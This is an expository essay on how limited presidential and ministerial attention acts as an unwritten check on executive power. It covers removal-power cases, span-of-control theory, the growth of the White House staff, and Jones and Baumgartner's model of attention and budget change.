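# Limited executive attention as an unwritten check on presidents and ministers

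## Legal authority and the capacity to use it

Presidents and prime ministers head organisations far larger than one person can follow. Their legal authority, meaning what the constitution and statutes permit them to order, extends to tax offices, embassies, laboratories and prisons. Their executive bandwidth, meaning the number of matters they and their close staff can learn about, decide and follow up in a given time, covers much less. No legislature enacted this limit, but it leaves most of the work of government to other people.

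In the United States, one elected president heads a civilian workforce of about 2.7 million. It shrank from 3.015 million in January 2025 to 2.738 million that November, according to official figures in the Washington Examiner's *Federal employment has fallen by 277,000 under Trump*. Just the News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show* gives a later, larger figure for the loss. The count includes postal workers but not the armed forces or the main intelligence agencies, according to the notes to FRED's *All Employees, Government* (2026).

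Nobody is sure how many federal agencies there are. Government Executive's *How Big is Government?* (2013) reported that even the compilers of an official sourcebook on the subject found "no authoritative list". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Many Federal Agencies Exist?* quotes two of the counts. One has 96 independent bodies and 220 units inside departments, and the other has 137 and 268. A president who spent sixty hours a week, all year, on the 405 agencies in the larger count would have less than eight hours a year for each.

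People the president never meets therefore make most of the decisions. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez 2023) draws on interviews with 39 current and former officials from eleven agencies. They usually understood the president's general values but rarely knew of a presidential preference on a specific question, and they thought that the president often had none. Thirty-nine interviews cannot show how often presidents intervene, officials may overstate their own role, and Bernstein and Rodríguez, both law professors, favor this diffusion of power. But Richard Pierce, a scholar they quote, wants strong presidential control and still concedes a "yawning gap" between the theory of such control and the reality.

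### How authority runs from the top

Article II of the US Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone. The department heads serve under the president, who nominates them, and the Senate confirms them. Congress often gives a power specifically to a department head or a commission rather than to the president. Department heads work through political appointees, whom the elected leadership chooses and who normally leave with it. Under these appointees are career officials, who are hired on merit and stay when governments change.

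In Britain, Parliament gives most statutory powers to "the Secretary of State", which in practice means the minister in charge of a department. The prime minister has few such powers and governs largely by choosing, moving and dismissing ministers. Civil servants, who serve whichever party is in office, take most decisions in the minister's name. English courts accept this because, as Lord Greene observed in the Carltona case of 1943, ministers have too many functions to attend to personally. An official's decision therefore counts in law as the minister's own.

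George Washington said it was impossible for one man to perform all the great business of the state, and Chief Justice John Roberts quotes him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

### One decision in five stages

A president might, for example, want a stricter rule on children's privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, decides when and how websites must obtain "verifiable parental consent" to collect a child's personal information.

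The limit here is attention, because someone in the White House has to notice the consent rule, which comes from one provision of one of the about 80 statutes the FTC administers. If no aide, legislator or campaigner brings the rule up, it stays as it is or the commission's own staff revise it. Bernstein and Rodríguez found that agencies mostly start work for reasons that have little to do with the president: a lawsuit, pressure from Congress, a new technology, or a career official who sees that an old regulation no longer fits.

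The president then needs to know what the present rule requires, how websites check who is a parent, and what a stricter test would cost. The people who know this are lawyers and specialists several levels down, and each level shortens what it passes up. Communication is the limit at this stage, because a president reading a two-page summary cannot easily tell what it left out.

Decisions take time from the president and from the few aides who can decide in the president's name. General values leave much undecided. Bernstein and Rodríguez give the example of protecting children from online predators. Everyone can agree on the aim, but dozens of people must still work out what protection consists of. The officials they interviewed said that presidential priorities often took shape during that work rather than before it.

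Presidents find it hard to get an instruction carried out as they intended. It goes to the commission's chair, then to the other commissioners, then to the staff who draft the text, answer public comments and defend the result in court. Some of the intention is lost or changed along the way, which organisation scholars call control loss. The president also needs suitable people at each level, and the agency needs the administrative capacity to carry a decision out, which means expertise, experience and organisation. Harry Truman had this problem in mind when he predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president and nothing would happen.

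The last step is checking whether the commission issued the rule, whether the text matches what the president wanted, and whether websites obey it. A leader who never checks leaves the final decision to the officials. Checking is constrained by span of control, the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior, and again by limited attention, since other matters have arrived by then.

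A shortage at any of these points is enough to stop the matter, so relieving the shortage at one point may only move the delay to another. Aides who bring in twice as many problems do not help a president who has no time to decide what to do about them. The same would be true of AI staff (AI systems that do the work of aides or officials) if they helped only with the reading.

Bernstein and Rodríguez found one case, the rules under the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law), in which the White House stayed involved throughout. Even then, it mainly set the timetable and questioned the agency in detail about whether each choice would survive in court. Interviewees did not describe it imposing specific policies. The questions came from the large staff of the Executive Office of the President, so even this rare close control was not exercised by the president personally.

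### Scarcity as a check

A leader who is short of time can intervene in any one matter but not in all of them, so the leader has to choose, and officials handle lower priorities under existing rules. Even high priorities may have to wait, and in the meantime facts emerge, opponents organise and anger fades. The leader also depends on other people to notice, explain, draft and inspect, and each of them learns of the plan early enough to object or suggest an alternative.

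Limited attention differs from a written veto because nobody has to judge the matter it blocks. When the Senate rejects a nominee or a judge blocks an order, identifiable people make a decision, usually for reasons that others can dispute. Lack of time may keep a president from correcting an agency's foolish mistake as well as from pursuing a grudge, and nobody can appeal against either omission. The check can also weaken without any vote when a leader acquires more aides or better tools.

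Limited attention also gives little protection to anyone the leader does single out, because a president with time for very few companies could still use several agencies against one of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court's majority in the Slaughter case, imagined a business out of favour with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, then face a new FTC rule against one of its trade practices, a workplace safety case, and a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator had just defined.

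### When subordinates refuse

In August 1971 John Dean, counsel to President Richard Nixon, wrote a memorandum on how to use the government against the administration's political enemies. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts that the leaders of the Treasury and of the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, declined to audit people just for being on a list. The White House had already picked its targets and made its wishes known, so the obstacle was the officials' refusal rather than a lack of time.

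Subordinate refusal occurs when an official deliberately delays, objects to, leaks or disobeys a leader's order. From outside it can look like the leader's neglect, since in both cases nothing happens, and an official who dislikes an order may well blame the backlog. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the leader with more hours and more aides. A neglected matter would then be dealt with, while a refused order would still not be carried out until somebody gave way or left.

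The two checks affect each other because overcoming a refusal takes time. The leader must discover it, argue, and perhaps find a replacement whom the Senate will confirm. Neither the Treasury secretary nor the tax commissioner had any legal protection against dismissal in 1971. They relied on their sense of duty to the law and on a strong custom that presidents keep out of individual tax cases. Point of Order, a legal blog critical of presidential power, argues that such resistance has since become much weaker, and that officials who now refuse to investigate or prosecute the president's enemies lose their jobs.

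### The removal cases

When officials refuse an order, the president's main legal recourse is to dismiss them, a power American lawyers have argued about since 1789. The dispute centers on the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president and that officials only exercise it on the president's behalf. Most of the litigation concerns whether Congress may restrict the removal of officials. Courts have examined far less the separate question of whether the president may also direct officials' decisions, or take over their powers and use them personally.

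The argument for the president's power to remove officials begins with his limited attention. Fisher Ames told the First Congress that the president would need no auxiliaries if he could personally execute all the laws. Since he could not, Ames argued, he had to be able to choose, control and remove his assistants. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned the same way in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The Court held the requirement invalid.

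Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress then created a series of independent agencies, and in 1937 the Brownlow committee, which Roosevelt had appointed, complained of a "headless fourth branch" of government. Later cases began to narrow the exception. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) the Court refused to extend it to an agency with a single director, but left it in place for multi-member commissions.

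In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the FTC's protection against removal violates the separation of powers and overruling whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Anyone within the president's "general administrative control" must now be removable at will. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* counts roughly two dozen agencies whose leaders lose their protection.

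The majority did not decide how its ruling affects the Federal Reserve, which may have a special historical status, or specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. It also did not say what happens to ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language could apply to virtually all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them.

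Even people who accept the decision's reading of the Constitution disagree about how much it changes in practice. Saikrishna Prakash, a leading defender of the unitary executive, thinks the change is modest because presidents already controlled a commission in practice once they had appointed a majority of its members. Point of Order replies that if appointments were enough, presidents would not have needed the removal power they fought for. That seems right, and Gorsuch gives another reason to think the change is large. Congress gave these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, quite possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. Those powers have now passed to the president, and Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take them back.

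Other measures also expanded the president's legal authority. A 2025 executive order extended White House review of draft regulations to many independent agencies, and a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual civil service protection.

The president's working day has not grown longer. In defense of the theory, Neomi Rao, a scholar and judge, has written that the Constitution concerns the possibility of control, not how much control a president actually exercises. On that view, it does not matter that most decisions never reach the president, as long as any of them could.

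Dismissal also takes little time. Trump needed only a short message to remove two commissioners, whereas a stricter consent rule would have to pass through all five stages. The fear of dismissal may save the president even more time. Prakash has acknowledged that if the ruling extends deep into the agencies, it will make officials "less resistant to presidential direction". If officials guess what the president wants and do it unasked, the president doesn't have to notice the issue, make a decision or give instructions. But they have to guess correctly, and most of those Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed had little information about what the president wanted on specific questions.

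## Span of control and the creation of the White House staff

Officials can guess a president's wishes more accurately if they see the president often, but a president has time to see only a few people often. Armies had long handled the same problem by having each commander deal directly with only a handful of subordinates. In the early twentieth century, management writers turned this custom into a doctrine about span of control and began to argue about the right number of subordinates. One of these writers later sat on the committee that persuaded Franklin Roosevelt to build a White House staff.

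Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, gave a well-known version of the doctrine in 1921. He wrote that the average human brain "finds its effective scope in handling from three to six ...". In his view, a chief with two deputies would not have enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton described a politician who took over munitions, gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself and nearly died of overwork. He thought the number should vary with rank, from about three near the top of an organisation to about six near the bottom, where each person carries less responsibility.

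Hamilton was offering a rule of thumb. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted his words in a chapter by V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant who thought the rule could be supported mathematically.

### Counting relationships

Graicunas argued that managers underestimate their load because they count only the people under them, when they also have to keep track of how those people deal with one another. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a direct single relationship with each. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted as two direct group relationships because Dick behaves differently when Harry is there, and Harry when Dick is there. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick are two cross relationships, which Tom has to allow for whenever they work together in his absence. Two subordinates therefore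 produce six relationships.

With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct single relationships. Each subordinate has a view of every other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships. To count the groups, take one subordinate and list every combination of colleagues who might be in the room with him. There are 2ⁿ/2 combinations, including the one in which he is alone with the boss, so he belongs to 2ⁿ/2 − 1 groups. Doing this for everyone gives *n*(2ⁿ/2 − 1) direct group relationships. The sum of all three kinds is

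*n*(2ⁿ/2 + *n* − 1).

For four subordinates this is 4 × (8 + 3), or 44. For five it is 5 × (16 + 4), or 100, and for twelve it is 12 × (2,048 + 11), or 24,708.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

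Going from four subordinates to five increases their number by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish that limit. Graicunas assumed that one person can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are the figures for four subordinates. The nearest he came to evidence was the psychologists' finding that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once. The formula also gives every possible group equal weight, so three colleagues who never meet count as much as three who share an office. Graicunas knew he could not weight the relationships, and thought it safest to use the most inclusive count. His alternative count, which includes each pair and each group only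 once, gives 41 relationships for five subordinates, fewer than the 44 he thought one person could manage.

He did allow exceptions. In the First World War the commander of a British infantry division had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had little regular business with one another. Routine work was another exception, since people on separate tasks rarely need coordinating. These exceptions are probably the most useful part of the chapter, because they suggest that a leader's load depends on how much the subordinates' work overlaps as well as on how many subordinates there are.

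### Wide spans or many layers

Luther Gulick, one of the book's two editors, was more cautious than his contributor. He wrote in his own essay that nobody had studied the question well enough to give a final answer. He thought the right number depended on the executive's abilities and on three conditions, which he called diversification of function, time and space. A chief whose subordinates all do similar work can supervise more of them than one who oversees several professions. Gulick used "time" to mean stability, since experienced people in a settled organisation need less supervision than newcomers. Space matters because a chief sees less of people who work in other buildings.

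A president is badly placed on all three counts. The departments handle everything from farm support to nuclear weapons, the people who run them normally leave with the president, and their staff work all over the world. Gulick's reasoning therefore implies a narrow span of control at the top of government.

Herbert Simon, then a young political scientist, objected in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that principles of this kind come in contradictory pairs, as proverbs do. He argued that the advice to keep spans narrow conflicts with an equally plausible rule that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before somebody acts on it. He illustrated this with two imaginary reports on a small health department. In the first, eleven employees all report to the health officer, who is swamped with detail, so the remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the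 second, the chief inspector and head nurse are already in place and causing delay, so the remedy is to abolish their posts and have nine people report to the health officer. Simon argued that the principle of a narrow span doesn't help in choosing between the two.

Narrower spans of control require more supervisors, and more layers of them, for the same workforce. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives the example of an organisation with 600 front-line workers. If each superior has four subordinates, it needs 202 supervisors in five layers. If each has five, it needs 150 supervisors in four layers. By the same arithmetic, the 2.7 million civilian employees of the US government would form eleven levels below the president with spans of four, and six with spans of twelve. Control loss can occur at each level. Officials in different branches of the hierarchy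 who disagree must also send the question up to the first superior they share and wait for an answer.

Simon complained that the advocates of narrow spans of control had never explained how they reached their numbers. Graicunas did explain his at length, but he assumed the limit he was trying to prove, so the complaint is right in substance.

Generations of textbooks treated Simon's article as settling the question. In 2013 Georgiou's *A Blast at the Past* defended Gulick, who had never claimed that one best number existed and had complained about the lack of research before Simon did. Gulick had described circumstances that make a span wider or narrower, and Georgiou argues that Simon ignored this and asked him for an optimum he did not believe in. The defence shows that Gulick did not invent a magic number, but any large organisation still has to balance narrow spans against short chains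 of command.

### A test in Texas schools

Hardly anyone tested Gulick's three conditions for more than sixty years. Meier and Bohte tested them with records from 678 Texas school districts, each with more than 500 students, for the years 1994 to 1997. They calculated two spans for each district. On average, school-level administrators supervised 13.8 teachers each, and central-office administrators supervised 2.4 school-level administrators each. They then estimated how each span varied with the diversity of the district's work, the district's size and number of campuses, and its stability.

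Gulick was partly right. Districts whose employees had a wider mix of jobs had narrower spans at both levels. Districts with high teacher turnover had narrower spans inside schools, but no detectable difference in the central office. The number of campuses, which stood for Gulick's element of space, had no statistically significant effect at either level. Districts with a greater variety of teaching programmes had wider spans, the opposite of what he would have predicted. Meier and Bohte suggest that specialised teachers work more independently and need less supervision. Together, the factors accounted for about a third of the variation in the first span and a quarter of the variation in the second.

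They also compared the spans with students' scores on state tests, controlling for class size, spending, teachers' pay and experience, and students' poverty and ethnicity. Districts with wider spans scored slightly higher. Each additional teacher per administrator was associated with an average score about a tenth of a point higher, while each additional student per class was associated with a score about nine-tenths of a point lower.

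This is some evidence against a general preference for narrow spans, but it is weak evidence about presidents. Districts with few problems may need fewer administrators, in which case good results would explain the wide spans. A ratio of teachers to administrators also doesn't show who reports to whom. Meier and Bohte expect their findings to hold mainly for organisations whose staff, like teachers, are trained professionals who do broadly similar work and use their own judgement, and a cabinet is very different from such an organisation.

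### The Brownlow Committee

Roosevelt had first tried to coordinate his government through meetings. Relyea (2008), in *The Executive Office of the President*, describes an Executive Council of 24 members, set up in July 1933, which brought the cabinet and the heads of the new economic recovery agencies to the White House every Tuesday. It was too cumbersome for useful discussion. Roosevelt added a smaller National Emergency Council that November and merged the two a year later, but the combined body also grew too large to do much work. He said he learned things there that some of his subordinates would not have wanted him to know, but by the end he was making "stump speeches" to people whose advice he had wanted to hear.

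In March 1936, a month before the council's last meeting, Roosevelt appointed three scholars and administrators, Louis Brownlow, Charles Merriam and Gulick, to study the management of the executive branch. The President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937), which historians usually call the Brownlow Committee, counted more than a hundred separate agencies that were supposed to report to the president. It compared them to the sheds and silos of an old farm, built over the years without a plan, and asked how anyone could know the affairs of them all. Graicunas's formula gives a 32-digit number of relationships for a hundred direct subordinates. No president managed anywhere near that many, because most agency heads rarely saw him and many agencies had little to do with one another.

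Congress first paid for a private secretary for the president in 1857, and in 1929 it added two more secretaries and an administrative assistant. "The president needs help," the committee wrote, and it asked for up to six more assistants with great physical vigour and "a passion for anonymity". They would gather information from the departments before the president made a decision, and afterwards make sure that every affected agency was told promptly. They would not make decisions, give orders or stand between the president and the department heads.

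These assistants would have eased the president's communication problems more than his lack of time for decisions. He would have received better information and his instructions would have traveled faster, but he would still have had to make each decision himself.

The committee proposed to reduce the number of people reporting to the president by putting all the administrative agencies into twelve large departments. By Graicunas's formula, twelve department heads produce 24,708 relationships, more than five hundred times his limit. Gulick endorsed the proposal in the same year that he published the formula. Graicunas made an exception for subordinates with separate work, but it doesn't apply here, because the committee expected department heads to disagree over their jurisdictions and wanted the president to settle the disputes. Graicunas thought this kind of cross relationship wore managers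 out.

Twelve departments makes more sense as a compromise between a narrow span of control and few layers of management. Four departments would each have had to absorb about 25 agencies, and would have needed another layer to manage them. Twelve would each have absorbed eight or nine.

### What Congress allowed

Roosevelt sent the report to Congress in January 1937. Three weeks later he announced a plan to add justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down some of his programmes. The court plan took up Congress's time and made any proposal to strengthen the president look like part of a grab for power.

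Legislators also objected to the report itself. Dearborn (2018), in *The Foundations of the Modern Presidency*, finds that they resisted most strongly where the committee relied on what is now called the unitary executive theory. On that basis, the committee wanted to move the independent regulatory commissions into the departments. It also wanted the Treasury to take over the power to approve spending in advance from the General Accounting Office, which many legislators regarded as an arm of Congress.

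Many members of Congress thought organising the executive branch was the legislature's job. Senator Josiah Bailey called it "our power", although he conceded that his colleagues were afraid of offending agencies with influence in their home states. Senator James Byrnes, who managed the bill, said Congress had been trying to merge bureaus for 150 years without success. Dearborn argues that this admission eventually made some presidential authority acceptable. Members came to believe that only someone elected by the whole country could confront the agencies' local supporters.

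A revised bill, which left the independent commissions alone, passed the Senate in March 1938 by 49 votes to 42. Opponents warned of dictatorship, a serious charge in the year Hitler annexed Austria. Roosevelt published a letter saying that he had neither the qualifications nor the inclination to be a dictator, but it only gave them more to quote. In April the House voted 204 to 196 to send the bill back to committee. The proposal for six assistants had met little opposition, but it failed with the rest of the bill.

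The Reorganization Act of 1939 was much more modest. It let the president appoint the six assistants and submit plans to move or abolish agencies, which would take effect unless both houses voted against them. He could not create new departments or abolish a function that Congress had established. The independent commissions and the audit stayed as they were. The authority to submit plans expired after two years, but Congress renewed it repeatedly until the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional.

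Roosevelt used the Act to set up the Executive Office of the President, which included the White House Office, for his personal aides, and the Bureau of the Budget, which he moved out of the Treasury. He also gathered some scattered functions into a new Federal Security Agency, but the plan for twelve departments had failed. Congress had refused most of the changes that would have narrowed the president's span of control and had given him assistants to help him manage a wide one. The executive order of September 1939, quoted in USAFacts' *White House staff definition*, kept to Brownlow's design and stated that the administrative assistants "shall have no authority over anyone in any department or agency" outside their own offices.

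### From six assistants to 1,700 staff

Brownlow later wrote that Roosevelt had never imagined how large the Executive Office would become. According to Hess and Pfiffner's *The Evolving Modern Presidency* (2020), the White House staff grew from about 40 aides under Roosevelt to about 450 in this century. The latest annual report to Congress lists 411 people on 1 July 2026, including 46 detailees (staff on loan from other agencies), according to Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* (2026).

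The wider Executive Office had 1,700 staff in January 2026, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Updated Contingency Plan For Shutdown Furlough* (2026). The largest part was the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to Roosevelt's budget bureau, with 518. The White House Office had 370, the Office of Administration 254 and the US Trade Representative 221. The total appears to leave out detailees, which may be why the National Security Council had only 27 staff, compared with the several hundred that Hess and Pfiffner reported earlier in the century. By this count, the Executive Office has about one staff member for every 1,600 federal civilian employees.

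As the White House staff grew, its work changed. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, organised the staff formally under a chief of staff but still expected cabinet members to run their departments. After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, John Kennedy stopped trusting the official consensus on foreign policy and told his adviser McGeorge Bundy to build "a little state department" inside the White House. Lyndon Johnson had an aide, Joseph Califano, develop social policy there instead of in the departments. Hess and Pfiffner report that presidential aides now sometimes gave instructions to cabinet members and their subordinates, which the 1939 order had ruled out for the original assistants. Richard Nixon, who regarded career officials as hostile, went further and built what amounted to a second bureaucracy to monitor the departments.

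Brownlow had imagined departments lending people to the president, as they do with current detailees. The Executive Office also lends staff to agencies. GAO, the congressional auditor that Roosevelt had tried to weaken, identified 206 people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, who held posts in the Executive Office between January 2025 and January 2026, some of whom also worked on loan in other agencies.

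### Who supervises the staff

The White House staff has taken a good deal of work off the president, so the executive can attend to more than it could in 1937. Aides now do work on foreign policy, trade and legal advice that the departments once did, and recruitment that the political parties once handled. They also let a White House follow a few subjects closely, as one did with the health insurance rules that Bernstein and Rodríguez studied.

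But several hundred aides are themselves an organisation, and the president can't supervise them all. Cohen and Walcott (2024), in *The Office of the Chief of Staff*, write that as late as the start of Jimmy Carter's presidency in 1977, one could argue that the White House didn't need a chief of staff. They think this is no longer true, and that someone other than the president has to oversee the operation. Hess and Pfiffner add that some later presidents tried to manage without a chief of staff and soon gave up. Having a chief of staff narrows the president's span of control but has the drawback Simon described, because the post adds a level between the president and most of the aides, and often between the president and the cabinet.

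Unsupervised aides can also act on their own. Under Ronald Reagan, White House staff arranged to sell arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, and illegally diverted the proceeds to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Hess and Pfiffner describe these aides as taking the initiative to do what they thought the president wanted, and see a similar failure of supervision in Watergate, where Nixon's men went beyond even the illegal work he had approved. In these cases the president's limited attention did not work as a check, because aides used his authority for things he had not examined, and people who received their requests could not easily tell whose decision they were obeying.

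Not all White House staff are there to help manage the government. In *Presidential Capacity*, Lowande and Birdsong (2024) compiled staff lists from 1995 to 2024 and traced people's careers through online profiles, obituaries and wedding announcements. They estimate that almost 45 per cent of recent staff have training or experience in communications, though only about a quarter have job titles in that field. They argue that presidents need the public to notice what they have done, and so use some of their staff to get credit for it. These aides do little to help a president find out what an agency is doing.

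Lowande and Birdsong also found that in a typical year of a president's term, about 36 per cent of the staff have never previously worked in any White House. Turnover in Congress, which scholars often describe as too high for good government, averages about 25 per cent. Gulick thought that newcomers needed the closest supervision, and the White House has well over a hundred of them every year.

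## How leaders divide scarce attention

A larger staff can bring a president more information, but the president still needs time to take it in. A hundred-page briefing takes an afternoon to read even if nothing in it is useful. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that information "consumes the attention of its recipients". Workman (2015) quotes this in *The Regulatory Process as an Attention Mechanism* to explain why policy makers need ways of choosing what to look at.

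The remark follows from Simon's wider theory of bounded rationality. Simon thought that people try to choose sensibly but have limited knowledge, memory and time, so they look at a few options, rely on rules of thumb and stop when they find one that is good enough. Economists had usually assumed that a decision-maker compares every option and picks the best.

Washington rarely lacks information. The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), point out that interest groups, think tanks and agencies supply it freely because a rival will if they don't. Congress has also set up several bodies mainly to write reports. The material varies in reliability, and the hard part is deciding which of it deserves a response.

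### One matter at a time

An organisation can deal with many matters in parallel because different people work on them. The tax agency processes returns while the weather service issues forecasts. A single person mostly works serially, leaving one subject before thinking properly about the next, and Jones and Baumgartner argue that political leaders handle policy topics in this way. Beckmann (2024), in *The president's day*, a study of presidents' schedules, quotes the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt on the result: however much a president knows, "his time remains the prisoner of first things first".

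Hiring more people mainly increases the work a government can do in parallel. If 400 agencies each sent the president one question a month, and each question took twenty minutes to answer, the president would spend 1,600 hours a year answering them. Twice as many agencies would take 3,200 hours. In practice, agencies settle most questions themselves, which is why most policies change little from year to year.

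### From ignored signals to sudden action

Jones and Baumgartner built a mathematical model of how policy changes when attention is scarce. It begins with signals that something may need attention, such as crime figures, complaints or intelligence reports. A government with unlimited attention would combine all the signals into an index, weighted by reliability and relevance, and change policy in proportion to the total.

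People tend to focus on one or two indicators and neglect the others. Before photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came out, policy makers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant. The photographs changed how much those problems mattered to them.

When leaders neglect a problem, the gap widens between current policy and the policy that full information would support, until the pressure crosses a threshold and the government acts. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this process on a computer with James Stimson. In their program, a signal above the threshold gets a full response, while a weaker one gets a partial response or none, and the unanswered part carries over to the next period.

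Suppose a problem produces a signal of 1 every year, and the government ignores the accumulated signal until it reaches a threshold of 2.5. The government does nothing for two years, then responds to the full accumulated signal of 3 in the third, even though the problem has been steady. The accumulated signal can also fall without government action, because a signal in the opposite direction cancels part of it.

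The response of 3 is large for one year but only makes up for the earlier neglect. A response can also be too large for the whole problem. Opponents may block a small change yet fail to stop a big one, and once a big change looks likely, other politicians join in and ask for more. To represent this, Jones and Baumgartner multiply the cube of the signal by a constant:

*R* = *bS*³,

where *R* is the response and *S* the signal. If *b* is 1, a signal of 0.5 produces a response of only 0.125, while a signal of 2 produces a response of 8. They chose the cube arbitrarily. What matters is that the curve starts almost flat and then steepens.

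### Why budget changes would have fat tails

The older theory, incrementalism, held that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it a little. In symbols,

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

where *P*ₜ is this year's policy, *P*ₜ₋₁ is last year's and *e*ₜ is the adjustment. If many separate influences add up to each adjustment, the central limit theorem applies. It states that the sum of many independent quantities, none of them dominant, roughly follows a normal curve even when the individual quantities do not. Most budget changes would then lie close to the average, and enormous ones would almost never occur. Steady growth in all programmes would move the centre of the curve without changing its shape.

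The central limit theorem does not guarantee a normal curve if one influence outweighs the rest, as it does when a decision-maker watches a single indicator. Jones and Baumgartner showed this with 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none normally distributed. They measured kurtosis, which rises when extreme values account for more of the spread and equals 3 for a normal curve. When the five indicators had equal weights, their sum had a kurtosis of 2.94. When one had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each, the kurtosis was 5.65.

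The cube rule had a much stronger effect. Cubing normally distributed signals once, to represent limited attention, gave a kurtosis of 36. Cubing them again, to represent the obstacles that American institutions put in the way of a decision, raised it to 977. Such a distribution has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails, meaning a great many tiny changes and far more huge ones than in a normal distribution.

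To test this on real decisions, they took the spending authority that Congress granted from 1947 to 2003, divided it into the budget office's spending categories and adjusted it for inflation. They then charted the annual percentage changes for all the categories together. The typical programme had grown by about 4 per cent a year, but there were more changes close to that figure, and more extreme ones, than in a normal curve. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets, American cities and Texas school districts.

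These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of incrementalism, but weaker evidence about attention. Some programmes have more variable budgets than others, and a mixture of normal curves with different spreads also has fat tails. A pooled chart could therefore look abrupt even if every programme changed incrementally. Constitutional obstacles could also produce fat tails. In the simulation with Stimson, decision-makers read their signals perfectly and faced only institutional friction, yet the resulting curve was much like the real one. The real curve was more extreme, and Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference to limited attention and bandwagons, which the simulation left out. That is plausible, but the budget figures cannot confirm it. The figures also reflect what Congress and the president did together, so they are poor evidence about the president's own attention.

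If the model is right, scarce attention gives officials and citizens uneven protection. Leaders may leave a programme alone for years and then change it more than anyone who had watched it steadily would have.

### What presidents' diaries record

Presidents' schedules offer more direct evidence, and the best source for them is the President's Daily Diary, a log of meetings, telephone calls and travel. The diarist is now an archivist on loan to the White House, according to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*. Live Science's *What does the president do all day?* describes the entry for 2 July 1964. It begins at nine with Lyndon Johnson's breakfast with his wife, includes a birthday note to his daughter and the signing of the Civil Rights Act at 6:45 p.m., and ends at 10:46 p.m., when he fell asleep on the plane to Texas. Few other leaders have left such detailed records, though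 Stalin's office kept a log of visitors.

Beckmann analysed nearly 40,000 presidential activities on nearly 2,000 days between 1961 and 2008, from John Kennedy to George W. Bush. In a summary of the research in the Bedrosian Center's *Inside the Oval Office*, he describes the days, about one in nine, as a representative sample and reports an extraordinary workload for every recent president. He also finds that the length of the working day and the mix of activities depend greatly on who is president. For example, IMD's *Two Charts Show Presidential Productivity Doesn't Depend on Early Rising* (2025), a business school's account of the book, reports that Jimmy Carter was at work by 6:30 in the morning, while Ronald Reagan started at about nine.

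*Speaking, Thinking, and Being President* (Beckmann and Kaminski, 2023) compares Carter and Reagan more closely, from Carter's first day in office to the end of Reagan's first term. It treats a schedule as an investment of scarce time in two activities, speaking and thinking. Every president has the same 24 hours, but one who has more stamina or works faster has more time to invest and may divide it differently. The records supported this, indicating that how a president did the job depended on stamina, efficiency and priorities as well as on the demands of the office.

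Sullivan (2021), in *The President's Work in 100 Days*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He used the diaries to reconstruct the first hundred days of ten presidents, from Dwight Eisenhower to George W. Bush, and sorted their time into ten duties. He found that the share of time given to each duty varied too little to set any one president apart. For instance, George H. W. Bush had a reputation for caring most about diplomacy, but Kennedy and Richard Nixon each spent more of their time on it.

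| Share of the logged day | Eisenhower and Kennedy | Johnson to George W. Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and family time | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| Managing White House decision-making | 8.1% | 14.9% |
| Diplomacy | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Managing the executive branch | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Military command | 11.0% | 9.9% |
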